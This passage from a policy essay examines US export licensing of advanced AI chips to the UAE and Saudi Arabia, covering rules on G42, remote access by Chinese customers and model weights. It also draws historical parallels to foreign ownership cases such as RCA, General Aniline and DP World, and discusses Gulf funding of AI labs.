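The exporter then looks up which groups BIS has placed the destination country in. A:5 is mostly close allies. D:4 contains countries that raise concerns about missile technology, including Saudi Arabia, and D:5 contains countries under an American arms embargo, including China. According to the law firm Covington, from May 2025 BIS in practice required licences for the best chips only for destinations in D:4, D:5 and one other restricted group, D:1.

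Chips sent to a friendly country can still need a licence because of who will use them or how. A company whose ultimate parent is headquartered in China needs one wherever it operates, as the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) reminded exporters in guidance of 31 May. An exporter also needs one if it knows that the chips will help China or another embargoed country with military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction.

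BIS can refuse an application, approve it, or approve it with conditions, which can be detailed. In January 2026 BIS ended its presumption against exporting chips like Nvidia's H200 to China and began to judge each application on its merits. The H200 is older than the Blackwell chips sold to the Gulf. Under the rule in the Federal Register, a seller may ship no more than half as many of these chips to China and Macau as it ships to American customers. The Chinese buyer must screen its own customers and keep unauthorised ones from using the chips remotely.

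After delivery, BIS officers can visit the site to check that the chips are still there and that the right company is using them. People who deliberately break the rules can go to prison for up to 20 years, and a company can face a civil fine of twice the value of the sale. BIS can also put a foreign buyer on its Entity List, which cuts the buyer off from most controlled American goods.

### What changes once the chips arrive

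A chip sale that needs a licence is illegal until BIS approves it. BIS can therefore ask for almost anything before the first shipment, including guards at the site, a list of customers, or a ban on Chinese equipment, and a buyer that wants the chips has to accept. CFIUS, by contrast, often has to find out about a deal and then object to it.

American law continues to apply to the chips after they leave the country, and the owner needs permission to resell them to many potential buyers. But American officials cannot enter a data centre in Abu Dhabi and switch the chips off. BIS has not always wanted a shutdown either, and its May guidance told genuine data-centre operators who were otherwise following the rules that they did not have to shut down.

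Once the chips are delivered, the exporting country's main threat is to withhold the next shipment. That matters a great deal to a company that wants to compete, because Epoch AI found that the world's AI computing capacity doubles about every seven months. A data centre that received no new chips for two years would end up with about an eleventh of its former share. But a government that only wanted to run a stolen model or search its citizens' messages could manage with the chips it already had.

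### The diffusion rule and the decision not to enforce it

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), published five days before Biden left office, extended the licence requirement for the best chips to every country, with exceptions for allies and approved buyers. It also put the weights of the most advanced closed models on the control list for the first time. Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* describes one of the rule's aims as keeping most AI data centres in the United States and allied countries, which is close to what Aschenbrenner wanted.

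Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply. On 13 May, BIS announced in a press release that it would not enforce the rule, which it called "overly complex, overly bureaucratic", and promised a much simpler one. According to Pillsbury, Senator Warren later asked the Comptroller General, who heads Congress's audit office, to decide whether the press release was itself a rule.

BIS left the diffusion rule in the regulations for another 18 months. To keep requiring licences for some Emirati buyers in July 2026, it relied on the worldwide requirement it had told its officers to ignore, as Covington explains. The 132-page replacement came in November 2026.

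### The Gulf licences of November 2025

Chip exports to the UAE and Saudi Arabia still needed licences under older rules after the US dropped the diffusion rule. In November 2025, BIS licensed exports of up to 35,000 Blackwell chips each to G42 and Humain, far fewer than the buyers had hoped for. Just Security reports that G42 had sought 100,000 chips a year and that Humain had advertised 600,000 over three years.

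Small licences suit the government because a buyer with enough chips for one 100-megawatt site has to apply again for the next site, and officials can check how it behaved before they decide. These licences also limited China's remote access to the chips, so a Chinese company could not simply rent chips it was not allowed to buy.

### The July 2026 rule for the UAE

The Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026) took effect on 10 July. It moved the UAE from country groups D:4 and D:3 (the latter for countries that raise concerns about chemical and biological weapons) to A:5. BIS still required a licence for advanced chips in the UAE but exempted buyers on a new list, Supplement No. 8, and it created no such list for Saudi Arabia.

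| Buyer of the best chips | For use in the UAE | For use in Saudi Arabia |
|---|---|---|
| Emirati government agencies, including the armed forces | No licence | Licence |
| G42 and Core42 | No licence until 6 April 2027 | Licence |
| Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI | No licence | Licence |
| MGX | Licence, with a promise of favourable review | Licence |
| Anthropic, Humain and others not on the list | Licence | Licence |

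Anthropic is the only leading lab missing from the list. Dario Amodei had objected to large training clusters in the Middle East, and the administration had blacklisted the company in March, so either Anthropic or the administration could have been responsible for its absence.

Egan, Leiter and colleagues point out in *BIS Liberalizes Export Licensing Rules for Shipments to the UAE* that the final recipient and every end user have to be on the list. An Emirati bank could not use G42's approval to get chips for its own server room. It could probably rent time on G42's chips, because BIS has long treated cloud computing as a service, not an export.

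BIS still has to approve each company by name, so Squire Patton Boggs objects to press reports that the rule made advanced hardware licence-free for the UAE. Just Security, a critic of the rule, says it gave the government and G42 "near-unfettered access". That description is more accurate for the companies building the largest AI data centres in the UAE, because they are already on the approved list.

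A company that wants to join the list can apply for an advisory opinion. The commerce secretary must decide within 30 days, after consulting the secretary of state and the president's national security adviser. The Pentagon and the Energy Department, which can review ordinary licence applications, have no formal part in the decision. BIS will consider an applicant's record and ability to comply, but Latham & Watkins note that the rule does not specify what an applicant must submit.

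BIS already had a stricter model. Under a 2024 scheme described by Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, a foreign data centre could receive chips without individual licences if its operator first met demanding standards for physical security and cybersecurity. The July rule also lets G42 receive chips without individual licences, but it publishes no such standards.

BIS expects the change to spare exporters about 50 licence applications a year, saving them 25 hours of paperwork worth $950. That estimate leaves out the months G42 spent waiting for an answer, which mattered far more to the company than the paperwork. But officials had only about one of these applications a week to review, so they could have decided faster without giving up the right to refuse.

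Talal Al Kaissi, who runs Core42, maintains that the UAE's new export status will strengthen AI security (Combs, 2026, *US decision to raise UAE export status will strengthen AI security*). He has a point if American companies end up running most of the chips, because they have their own models to protect. It is harder to see how removing the conditions on G42's own shipments would improve security.

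Humain still needs a licence for each purchase, so the United States keeps the leverage over Saudi Arabia that it gave up over the UAE. Just Security doubts that this difference can last and expects Saudi Arabia and Israel to ask for the same treatment as the UAE.

### Whether an American G42 would be safer

G42 and Core42 will lose their approval on 6 April 2027 unless they "become U.S. companies", a phrase the July rule does not define, or persuade BIS to extend it. G42 has reportedly promised to become mostly American-owned. In July, Al Bayan's *«وول ستريت جورنال»: «جي 42» تبحث بيع أسهم إلى مستثمرين أمريكيين* (2026), citing *The Wall Street Journal*, reported that G42 was considering selling some of its shares to American investors.

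The condition makes ownership a security tool. American prosecutors could charge an American parent company's directors, and American courts could demand its records, so a company headquartered in Virginia would find it harder to ignore BIS than one in Abu Dhabi.

Selling 51% of G42's shares would not necessarily transfer control of the company. Anthropic's founders can outvote all of its public shareholders with a single share, and Sheikh Tahnoon could keep a share with similar voting power in G42. The Pentagon's FOCI officials ask who can direct a company as well as who owns it, and BIS would have to ask the same about G42 for the sale condition to have much effect.

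A change of owner would not move the data centre out of the Emirati government's reach. The new shareholders, like the old ones, would earn more if G42 rented out more computing power, so they might be no stricter about its customers.

The condition is in tension with the argument for state control, whose advocates do not trust private American owners with a lab in California. Officials decided that such owners would be a sufficient safeguard for chips in Abu Dhabi. They may be wrong, but in that case the first thing to reconsider is the list in Supplement No. 8, which a government can change without owning a lab.

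### Chinese customers in Gulf data centres

For years, Chinese companies could rent abroad the chips they could not buy. BIS concluded in 2009, and reaffirmed in 2014, that providing computing power over a network was not an export, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*. In May 2025 BIS warned that training models for Chinese customers might need a licence, but only if the provider knew the model was for military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction.

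In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would give the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) explicit power over remote use of chips (Latham & Watkins, *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs*). In November the administration reached a similar result without the Act. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since 19 November, regulates chip exports rather than the rental of computing power. An exporter now needs a licence if it knows that the chips will go to a data centre that provides a large amount of computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or another D:5 country.

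The July rule's licence requirement applies to data centres anywhere, including the Gulf. G42 is not exempt, because being on the UAE list never overrode the separate controls on end users and end uses, which now include this requirement. If G42 installed its chips first and signed up Chinese customers later, it would need a licence for the change. Data centres that already had such customers must get a licence within 90 days, by 17 February 2027, or face restrictions on future exports.

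The rule therefore restores much of what Just Security thought the United States lost in July, when the limits in G42's licences stopped applying.

The requirement applies once Chinese customers have access to more than 12 million TPP at one data centre, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). At 15,800 TPP each, that is about 760 H100s, or 0.3% of the first phase of Stargate UAE. Those chips, running at 40% of their nominal speed, would need about ten years to do 10²⁶ calculations, the amount of training at which the diffusion rule's control on model weights began. The threshold is low enough to keep a Chinese lab from training a frontier model at any one data centre without a licence, but a customer could run many copies of an existing model below it.

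Operators must add up the computing power in "linked data centres", which share work as a single system. A Chinese company could still rent 700 chips from each of several unconnected providers. The rule also exempts the recommendation systems that online shops and social media companies use, and an operator may struggle to tell whether a customer is ranking videos or training a model.

How well export licensing works depends heavily on what the data centre's owner knows and chooses to report. Chips moving through a port leave shipping records, but a Chinese customer behind a shell company in Dubai may look like any other account. BIS requires operators to investigate direct and indirect Chinese ownership. It threatens countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions, new licence requirements and a lower status in the export system, which for the UAE could mean losing its place in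 A:5.

The November rule also requires licences for advanced chips bound for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS considers chips more likely to be diverted than in most countries. Companies with American headquarters are exempt if the exporter files reports. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) describes these reports as monthly. If G42 moved its headquarters to the United States, it might qualify for the exemption. The April deadline would then have made it easier for G42 to expand into Malaysia.

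### Whether model weights need a licence

BIS controls a chip at Stargate UAE more strictly than the model that will run on it, though the model is more valuable. The diffusion rule would have used its control on model weights to regulate cloud services too. National Law Review's *Throwing Away the Toaster* explains that BIS would have presumed, in certain cases, that a provider renting computing power to a Chinese company was helping it obtain a controlled model without permission.

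The November 2026 rule removed the entry for model weights, 4E091, from the control list, as Morrison Foerster reports. A lab that copies its weights to a server in Abu Dhabi is still exporting them, but software without an entry on the list can generally go to a country like the UAE without a licence, unless the lab knows of a forbidden user or use. G42 and OpenAI can also receive chips there without a licence. For now, OpenAI could probably equip Stargate UAE with chips and load its best model there without applying to BIS for a licence.

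The American Action Forum sees the June 2026 restriction on Anthropic's models as a sign that export controls are spreading to AI systems. The restriction was a strange place to start, because other labs could still send complete copies of their models to foreign data centres, where the risk of theft is much greater.

A licence for exporting model weights could be enforced even though weights are files that customs inspections can't catch. There are only a handful of frontier labs, all of them in the United States or owned by American companies, and each knows where its models run. BIS could watch them more easily than it can watch the many resellers who handle chips. A licence could let labs serve customers from secure sites in allied countries and set security standards for the Gulf. BIS created the first control on model weights without new legislation and could create another.

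BIS could also require data centre owners to protect the weights as a condition of getting chips. It can still do so in Saudi Arabia, but for the approved buyers in the UAE it would first have to amend the July rule.

### Smuggling and inspection

The largest suspected diversion of chips in 2026 involved Megaspeed, a company based in Singapore. It reportedly made $12 billion of deals for Nvidia chips, some of which may have gone to China (Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) described the Commerce Department's new rule as the first policy response to the Megaspeed scandal.

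The exports to the Gulf that BIS licensed for G42 and Humain in November 2025 could fill two 100-megawatt data centres. Two complete data centres of that size would cost about $7.6 billion, based on Epoch's figures, so the deals with Megaspeed were worth considerably more than the licensed exports.

Officials have not proved that Megaspeed diverted chips, and the case is weak evidence of how well licences work, because before November 2026 a company in Singapore could buy Nvidia's best chips without a licence unless it was Chinese-owned or the seller knew of a forbidden use. Nobody in Washington had to examine Megaspeed before the chips left. The case is better evidence for requiring licences in more places, as BIS then did, than it is evidence that licences fail.

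None of the five countries that BIS singled out is in the Gulf. BIS describes the UAE as a busy trading hub whose connections smugglers could exploit, and it keeps an export control officer there to work with the Emirati authorities. BIS has only several hundred staff, and in the mid-2020s it had about a dozen such officers abroad, who also have to check aircraft parts, machine tools and everything else on the control list.

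A shortage of inspectors is less of a handicap in Abu Dhabi than in Singapore. An officer can visit one large campus and count the racks, whereas chips sold through resellers may be in hundreds of places. It would be hard to remove thousands of heavy, liquid-cooled servers from Stargate UAE without anyone noticing. Remote use is harder to detect because the customer can change while the servers stay in place. Officials would need usage records, customer lists and people who could interpret them. Checking a few large Gulf sites properly would require more specialists, but not many.

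### How long a licence policy lasts

Critics complain that a licence is only as firm as the administration granting it, and much of the record since January 2025 supports them. BIS gave up the diffusion rule two days before companies had to comply. In September 2025 it extended its restrictions to companies owned by listed firms. According to the Federal Register, it suspended that rule for a year in November, during a trade truce with China. Two months later it opened the way for sales of H200-class chips to China. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* noted that Congress was considering tighter limits on remote access at the same time, which "sent mixed signals".

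The UAE's treatment raises a more serious suspicion, that private business ties influenced licensing. Just Security reports that BIS approved the 2025 shipments after Sheikh Tahnoon had bought a half-billion-dollar stake in a cryptocurrency company founded by the families of President Trump and his Middle East envoy, Steve Witkoff. MGX used the same company's digital currency for a $2 billion investment in Binance, a cryptocurrency exchange, according to a CNBC report republished as *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026). Warren demanded that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick testify about the rule and its promise of favourable review for MGX.

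These reports do not establish that G42 got the chips because of the investments. But the public cannot check the decision against a published standard, because BIS never released the terms of the 2025 licences and set no detailed test for joining the 2026 list. With both, outsiders could at least judge whether G42 qualified for approval.

BIS can also tighten its rules quickly. The November rule took effect three days after BIS filed it, without prior public comment. Treasury and National Security Council officials wrote it and told BIS to issue it, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations told Stan that this was unprecedented in their experience. Other parts of the government were able to act when BIS had not.

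However, a later president cannot undo a lenient decision as easily as a strict one. BIS can approve a wrongly refused shipment the next year, and the buyer has lost only time. After a wrong approval, a later administration can refuse further chips and threaten penalties, but the chips already shipped stay in the Gulf. A president who takes office in January 2029 could inherit a complete Stargate UAE. This is the best reason to doubt that licensing alone can contain the risk, and it applies much more to the open-ended approvals of July 2026 than to the limited licences of November 2025.

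Congress could make the policy harder to reverse. It could cap the Gulf's chips by law, require BIS to publish its security conditions, or require notice before BIS adds a foreign company to an approved list, as it does for large arms sales. A president could veto such a law, and a later Congress could repeal it. But if BIS again had to approve chips for one data centre at a time, no administration could commit its successors to much before they could review it.

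## Earlier cases of foreign ownership and state control

The US government has dealt with foreign capital in strategic industries before. British interests controlled the main American radio company until 1919, and a German-linked chemical firm supplied dye for the army's uniforms until 1942. Oil exporters bought American shares in the 1970s, and a company owned by Dubai bought port contracts in 2006. Of the companies involved, the government came to own only the chemical firm outright, and within about a year it was planning to sell it.

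### British Marconi and the US Navy

In 1912 the only important company running radio stations in the United States was American Marconi, a subsidiary of British Marconi. Radio then meant wireless telegraphy, which sent coded messages between ships, coasts and continents. Britain already dominated undersea cables, and American officials feared that it would dominate radio too. *Attempts to Establish a United States Government Radio Monopoly* (Howeth, 1963), a chapter of the Navy's official history, says that American Marconi tried to persuade people that Americans owned much of its stock. When the US Shipping Board demanded a sworn statement that Americans owned more than half, the company could not provide one.

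The government first used ordinary pressure on American Marconi. In 1915 it refused to help the company win concessions in South America because of the company's foreign affiliation. Around the start of the First World War, American Marconi's general manager, Edward Nally, asked why the company got so few government orders. Stanford Hooper, the naval officer who pushed hardest for American control of radio, told him there were "a lot of things about your company we do not like". Hooper wanted better equipment and American shareholders. The company changed its sales methods but kept its British owners.

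In December 1916, Navy Secretary Josephus Daniels asked Congress to buy every commercial radio station within two years and to license no new ones. The bill before the House would also have limited foreign shareholdings in radio companies and barred foreigners from serving as their officers.

In *Secretary of the Navy Josephus Daniels to President Woodrow Wilson*, Daniels (1917) called radio "a natural Government monopoly", mainly because stations drowned out one another's signals. He gave the harm that stations "under foreign influence" could do as a further reason. Someone, probably Daniels, marked the letter "Do not send", but he had also stressed interference to Congress. Like Aschenbrenner a century later, he wanted government control mostly for reasons that would have applied to a wholly American company.

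After the United States entered the war in April 1917, the Navy took over 59 commercial stations, regardless of who owned them. It later bought the coastal stations of American Marconi, a company from an allied country. By contrast, the Alien Property Custodian, the official in charge of enemy assets, seized the German-linked stations at Sayville, New York, and Tuckerton, New Jersey, according to a 1922 article by Hooper in the magazine Radio Broadcast.

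After the armistice Daniels asked Congress to make naval control permanent. A Pennsylvania congressman accused him of buying the stations without Congress's consent, after its committee had declined to approve the purchase. The Republicans, who favoured private industry, had just won both houses, and on 16 January 1919 the committee unanimously shelved the bill.

### The blocked sale that led to RCA

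The dispute that finally removed the British owners began with a proposed sale to a foreign customer. General Electric (GE) had developed the Alexanderson alternator, the best machine then available for sending radio messages across an ocean. British Marconi offered $3,048,000 for 24 complete transmitters, then another $1 million towards development costs, and wanted exclusive use of the technology.

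*The Navy and the Radio Corporation of America* (Howeth, 1963) describes how Hooper and Admiral William Bullard met GE's leaders in New York on 7 and 8 April 1919. Bullard argued that the sale would give Britain a monopoly of world communications. GE's directors replied that no American company could afford the machines and that they owed it to shareholders to recover the cost. After more appeals to their patriotism, they voted to end talks on the sale. Bullard also reportedly said that President Wilson wanted an American-controlled radio company, but nobody examined Wilson's part until 1929, when Wilson and Bullard were both dead.

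GE had now spent more than $1 million on a machine with no ready buyer, so it decided to create a buyer. GE and the Navy drafted a charter for an American radio company, and the Navy promised to urge Congress to give the company a monopoly. Daniels still preferred public ownership and would not sign before consulting the Cabinet and Congress, so GE went ahead without him.

On 5 September 1919 British Marconi's directors reluctantly sold GE 364,826 shares in American Marconi, partly because they believed Congress might legislate against foreign control anyway. The Radio Corporation of America (RCA) was formed on 17 October and soon took over American Marconi's business and staff.

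RCA set aside 2 million of its own common shares to exchange for American Marconi's stock. If the exchange was one for one, the British shares, which Howeth calls "controlling", were only about 18% of the company. A minority stake can evidently give control when the other shareholders are scattered. Anthropic's founders and Elon Musk avoid that problem by keeping most of the votes.

RCA's articles required every director and officer to be an American citizen and barred foreigners from holding or voting more than 20% of the stock. They also allowed the government to take part in the company's affairs as far as the directors thought advisable. Bullard attended 29 of 32 meetings to present the government's views. His attendance gave the Navy a good source of information but not the final say, so RCA was not under state control.

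The Navy soon had reason to regret its lack of power over RCA. The company refused to sell vacuum tubes to rival radio operators, or to shipowners who did not use its equipment or maintenance service. Hooper complained in December 1920 that several people at RCA were determined to have a monopoly. RCA did not relax this policy until April 1922, and then only with conditions. Time's *A Radio Monopoly?* reported that the Federal Trade Commission had found that RCA had a virtual monopoly of the industry.

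Advocates of state control can fairly argue that creating RCA as a private company removed British control but left the government unable to direct a company it had helped to create. But RCA's offence was against its competitors, which competition law can address, and the Navy itself had pressed for a monopoly in long-distance radio.

### Foreign ownership limits in radio law

Congress applied RCA's 20% limit to the whole industry in the *United States Radio Act of 1927*. A company could not hold a radio licence if it had any foreign officer or director, or if foreigners could vote more than 20% of its stock. Foreign governments could not hold licences. These limits came out of the Navy's campaign against British wireless telegraphy, although people now associate them with broadcasting and propaganda.

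The Communications Act of 1934 kept similar limits, which regulators have since loosened. The Federal Communications Commission applies a 20% limit to foreign holdings in a broadcaster and a 25% benchmark to foreign holdings in its American parent company. It can approve holdings above that benchmark case by case. Rupert Murdoch, the Australian media owner, became an American citizen in 1985, so the limits no longer applied to him. At the House hearing *Trade Implication of Foreign Ownership Restrictions on Telecommunications Companies*, the sponsor of a repeal bill called the law an anachronism.

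Congress could easily write a similar cap for frontier labs, and it would bind every lab equally, as Dario Amodei said he would have preferred. But a 20% cap would probably change little. MGX appears to own 1% to 3% of Anthropic, and no Gulf fund has announced a seat on a lab's board. A cap low enough to affect MGX would be far stricter than anything Congress imposed on the British in radio.

### The seizure of General Aniline

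General Aniline and Film, an American maker of dyes, photographic film and copying machines, began as one of the main foreign operations of IG Farben, the German chemical trust. By 1941 a Swiss company, I.G. Chemie (later called Interhandel), owned most of its shares. Swiss officials maintained that Interhandel had cut its ties with IG Farben in 1940, but the American government considered it a front for the German company.

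Officials tried lesser measures before taking General Aniline. They froze some of its shares and, from June 1941, allowed it to operate only under a Treasury licence. Its directors tried to persuade the Swiss to sell to Americans. Time reported in 1941 that a buyer might face an antitrust indictment, and that the sellers could not collect the money unless they satisfied the Treasury that they had no Nazi ties. The government's controls therefore helped to prevent a private sale. The company also appointed John Mack, a friend of President Roosevelt, as its president and brought well-known Americans onto the board.

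These changes did not satisfy the Treasury once the United States was at war. By early 1942 it had 50 agents inside General Aniline and had dismissed five German-born executives, according to *Time*'s "Strange Doings at Aniline". The company made 90% of the khaki dye for American uniforms, and three German citizens at its film plant had developed footage of secret tank tests. *Time* described many opportunities for spying and sabotage but no proven case of either.

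On 16 February 1942 the US Treasury took about 97% of General Aniline's shares. The seizure order and the company's annual reports are among the American filings in the International Court of Justice's *Interhandel Case*. The government told the new board to replace dismissed staff with competent Americans, put the factories to work for the war and never let the company return to German ownership. The board reported that replacing executives, engineers and chemists in wartime was its hardest task. The company had relied on Germany for its research, so the board had to build a research organisation almost from nothing.

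General Aniline is the best historical evidence for a state takeover, because it relied on its foreign parent for technical knowledge and a change of shareholders would not have made it independent. The frontier labs are in nearly the opposite position, since they already have the technical knowledge that the Gulf states want.

The Alien Property Custodian took over the shares from the Treasury. The Office of Alien Property Custodian's *Annual report for the period March 11, 1942 to June 30, 1943* describes three levels of control: taking title to a business, supervising it without taking title, and issuing rules that its owners had to follow. The office left managers alone as long as production was satisfactory. It planned to sell the companies to private bidders and, in important cases, to put the shares in voting trusts so that enemies could not buy them back.

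The government nevertheless kept General Aniline for 23 years, mainly because Interhandel sued to recover its shares. Switzerland took the dispute to the International Court of Justice, which declined to hear it in 1959. Congress authorised a sale in 1962, with the proceeds to be held until the lawsuit ended. Supporters of the sale expected the company to grow faster under private owners and wanted money to pay Americans with war claims. The State Department favoured a settlement to remove a long-standing source of friction with the Swiss owners, according to JTA's *State Department Claims Initiative for Turning Over German Assets*.

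Time reported that the Justice Department sold the company by sealed bid in 1965, and that it was the largest of 434 enemy companies the government had seized during the war and the one it held longest. If a neutral country's claim could delay a sale for two decades, seizing shares from an ally such as the UAE would probably bring at least as much litigation.

### Oil money and the founding of CFIUS

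After oil prices rose in 1973, members of the Organization of the Petroleum Exporting Countries (OPEC) had a lot of money to invest, and they put some of it into American government bonds and company shares. Some people in Washington suspected political motives. They had some reason to, since Arab producers had recently cut off oil to the United States over its support for Israel.

President Ford created the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) on 7 May 1975 through *Executive Order 11858* to monitor foreign investment and coordinate policy on it. According to a Treasury memorandum quoted by the Congressional Research Service, the purpose was to "dissuade Congress from enacting new restrictions", though later archival research suggests that this was only part of the reason. The law firm Wilson Sonsini's *Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS)*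 states that the committee had no enforcement power until 1988, when Congress passed the Exon-Florio Amendment, which let the president block foreign takeovers on national security grounds.

Of the four cases, the oil states' investments under President Ford are most like the Gulf funds' holdings in AI labs, because those states were buying financial stakes and the American government mostly welcomed them. Ford's response was mild, but it was partly meant to head off stronger measures, so it is poor evidence that monitoring was enough.

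### Dubai Ports World

In 2006 DP World, owned by the government of Dubai, bought P&O, a British company with contracts to manage terminals at six major American seaports. CFIUS had cleared the deal after DP World gave written assurances about security. President George W. Bush defended it, but politicians in both parties argued that it would endanger the ports.

In 2006, DP World, an Emirati state company, was set to take over terminals at several American ports. A foreign company was already running the terminals, and American agencies would have kept responsibility for customs and coastal security. Opponents objected specifically to control by an Emirati state company. After a House committee voted overwhelmingly to block the deal, DP World promised to give up the American operations and sold them to a division of the American insurer AIG. The next year, Congress rewrote the law on CFIUS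 to require closer scrutiny of purchases by foreign governments.

The government did not take over any port terminals, but the DP World dispute shows that approval from a president and his officials may not protect an Emirati investment if Congress turns against it. MGX's stakes in the labs are much smaller than DP World's control of P&O, though many members of Congress now consider the labs' technology more important than port management.

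### Comparing the four cases

| Case | Was the owner's state an enemy? | Was the country at war? | Did officials try a lesser remedy first? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American Marconi | No, Britain was an ally | Yes when the Navy took the stations; the fighting had ended before RCA's creation | Yes: they withheld orders and diplomatic help | Sale to a private American company |
| General Aniline | Yes, if the Swiss owner was a front for IG Farben | Yes | Yes: a freeze, a licence and a changed board | Government ownership, then a private sale |
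| OPEC investments | No | No | Monitoring was the only remedy | Investors kept their holdings |
| DP World | No | Yes, in Iraq and Afghanistan | Yes: written security assurances | Sale to a private American company |

War and enemy ownership seem to have had different effects. During the First World War, the US government took over American telephone and telegraph companies as well as radio stations, and later returned them, so a company could lose control of its operations in an emergency even without foreign owners. The government took property outright when it believed the owner was an enemy, but relied on a sale, a cap on foreign ownership or monitoring when the owner came from a friendly country.

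None of the four cases involved Washington permanently taking over a company because investors from a partner state held a minority of its shares. The UAE has been a partner. It supported the United States in this year's war with Iran, and both the Biden and Trump administrations sought its money. If the pattern held, Gulf investors would face closer review or perhaps a forced sale, and the labs would stay private. If the UAE became hostile, the closest precedent for its shares would be General Aniline, but a government could seize a 2% stake in Anthropic without taking over the company.

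Four selected cases cannot establish a rule, because they leave out the many foreign investments that caused no dispute. The single long government takeover combined war, a suspected enemy owner and almost complete foreign ownership, so nobody can tell which of these was decisive. The Manhattan Project does not help separate these factors, because it had no foreign shareholders to remove. Politics also affected the results, and Daniels might well have got his permanent monopoly if his party had won the 1918 elections.

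Advocates of state control can add that a stolen AI model might do far more damage than a foreign-owned radio company or dye works. That is a reasonable objection to relying on precedent, but it has little to do with who owns a lab's shares.

The earlier cases involve foreigners who owned businesses in America, whereas a data centre in Abu Dhabi puts American technology within a foreign state's reach. The nearest parallel is General Electric's plan to sell alternators to British Marconi. The Navy persuaded GE to drop the plan without taking control of the company, but GE then had no customer for an expensive machine until it set up RCA. If Washington told OpenAI to refuse Gulf money, OpenAI would similarly need another source of funds.

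## Whether state control would end foreign dependence

A government that made OpenAI refuse Gulf money would have to replace that money. It would also have to turn down the next Gulf offer, which would come to officials instead of to Sam Altman. The fifth step in the case for state control assumes that the government could do both.

### Replacing the money

Foreign state investors supply a small part of the money for the AI build-out. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion* that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle have promised to spend that amount, mostly on data centres, equipment and energy. Bloomberg's October 2026 count comprises $1.3 trillion in future lease payments, some spread over 30 years, and $1.9 trillion in other purchases, including a few unrelated to AI, such as those for Meta's consumer devices. MGX's entire $49 billion outside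 fund is about 1.5% of the total.

Comparing a single year is fairer. The five companies could spend as much as $828 billion in 2026, according to *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). Most state investors keep their amounts private, so any estimate of their share is rough. The low estimate below adds MGX's maximum annual budget of $10 billion to the $3 billion that Humain paid for xAI shares. It leaves out Qatar and Singapore, but it also assumes that MGX spent its whole budget on labs, which is unlikely. The high estimate adds the $50 billion that Altman has reportedly sought from Gulf funds, as if they had paid all of it this year. The last column compares both estimates with the $237 billion that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI raised in their four large private rounds of 2026.

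| Estimate | Gulf money for labs in 2026 | Compared with the five companies' spending | Compared with the labs' private rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | $13bn | 1.6% | 5% |
| High | $63bn | 8% | 27% |

The labs rent much of their computing from these companies, so their rent will help pay for the buildings. Gulf money therefore matters more than its share of construction suggests, because it goes to the part of the industry with the least cash of its own.

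American technology companies could cover the low estimate fairly easily, though they have less to spare than they did. Bloomberg reported that Alphabet and Meta now spend more cash than their businesses generate, and that Oracle expects to keep doing so until 2028. Fears about AI spending contributed to a $1 trillion fall in the value of the Nasdaq 100 index in October. AI labs could also raise money on the stock market. Anthropic expected its listing and the accompanying share sale to raise nine times the low estimate, so it could probably do without new Gulf money for now. That would be harder for OpenAI, which is still private and losing more money.

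The Treasury could also pay. *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (Schneier and Sanders, 2026) puts the research and development budget that Congress manages at about $200 billion. The low estimate is about 6% of that, and the high one is nearly a third. But if a takeover also drove away private investors, the government would have to replace all $237 billion, which is more than the whole research budget.

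The government would have to borrow much of the money to fund the labs, and foreigners, including Gulf states, hold much of its debt. But a foreign bondholder has no claim on a lab and could hardly threaten to stop lending to the United States over the site of one data centre. Public money would therefore remove much of the pressure that worried Dario Amodei. Congress could get most of this benefit by lending to private labs on condition that they take no money from foreign states.

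### The president's family and Sheikh Tahnoon

The officials who would have to refuse Gulf offers work for a president whose family has its own business with Abu Dhabi. Donald Trump and his sons launched the cryptocurrency company World Liberty Financial in September 2024 with Steve Witkoff and Witkoff's sons. In January 2025, four days before the inauguration, a company linked to Sheikh Tahnoon agreed to buy 49% of it for half a billion dollars. Eric Trump signed the deal, which *The Wall Street Journal* revealed a year later.

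About $187 million of the first $250 million went to Trump family entities and $31 million to entities tied to Witkoff, according to a letter from House Oversight Democrats (2026). The president owns 70% of one of the Trump entities. G42's chief executive and its general counsel took two of World Liberty's five board seats, alongside Eric Trump and Zach Witkoff. According to Senate Banking Democrats' *American National Security for Sale*, a third G42 executive became World Liberty's chief strategic adviser while keeping his job at G42.

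MGX paid for its $2 billion investment in Binance with World Liberty's USD1, a stablecoin whose issuer promises to redeem each coin for a dollar. Until coins are redeemed, the issuer invests the dollars it has received and earns interest on them. Bloomberg calculated that a 4% return on $2 billion would bring in $80 million a year, of which about $30 million would go to the Trump family.

President Trump's business ties to the Gulf are much closer than any that a Gulf fund is known to have with a frontier lab. MGX has a small stake in Anthropic and no announced seat on its board. According to figures in Basis Desk's *Trump Defends World Liberty Financial Stake, Denies Role* (2026), Sheikh Tahnoon's side bought more of World Liberty than the roughly 38% that a Trump company holds. A defence contractor with a 49% foreign shareholder would have to report that holding on Standard Form 328 and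 agree on safeguards before handling secrets, but no such rule applies to a president.

### What is documented and what is inferred

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| January 2025 | Sheikh Tahnoon's side agrees to buy 49% of World Liberty |
| March 2025 | CFIUS clears G42's investment in Cerebras |
| Early May 2025 | World Liberty announces that MGX will use USD1 for the Binance investment |
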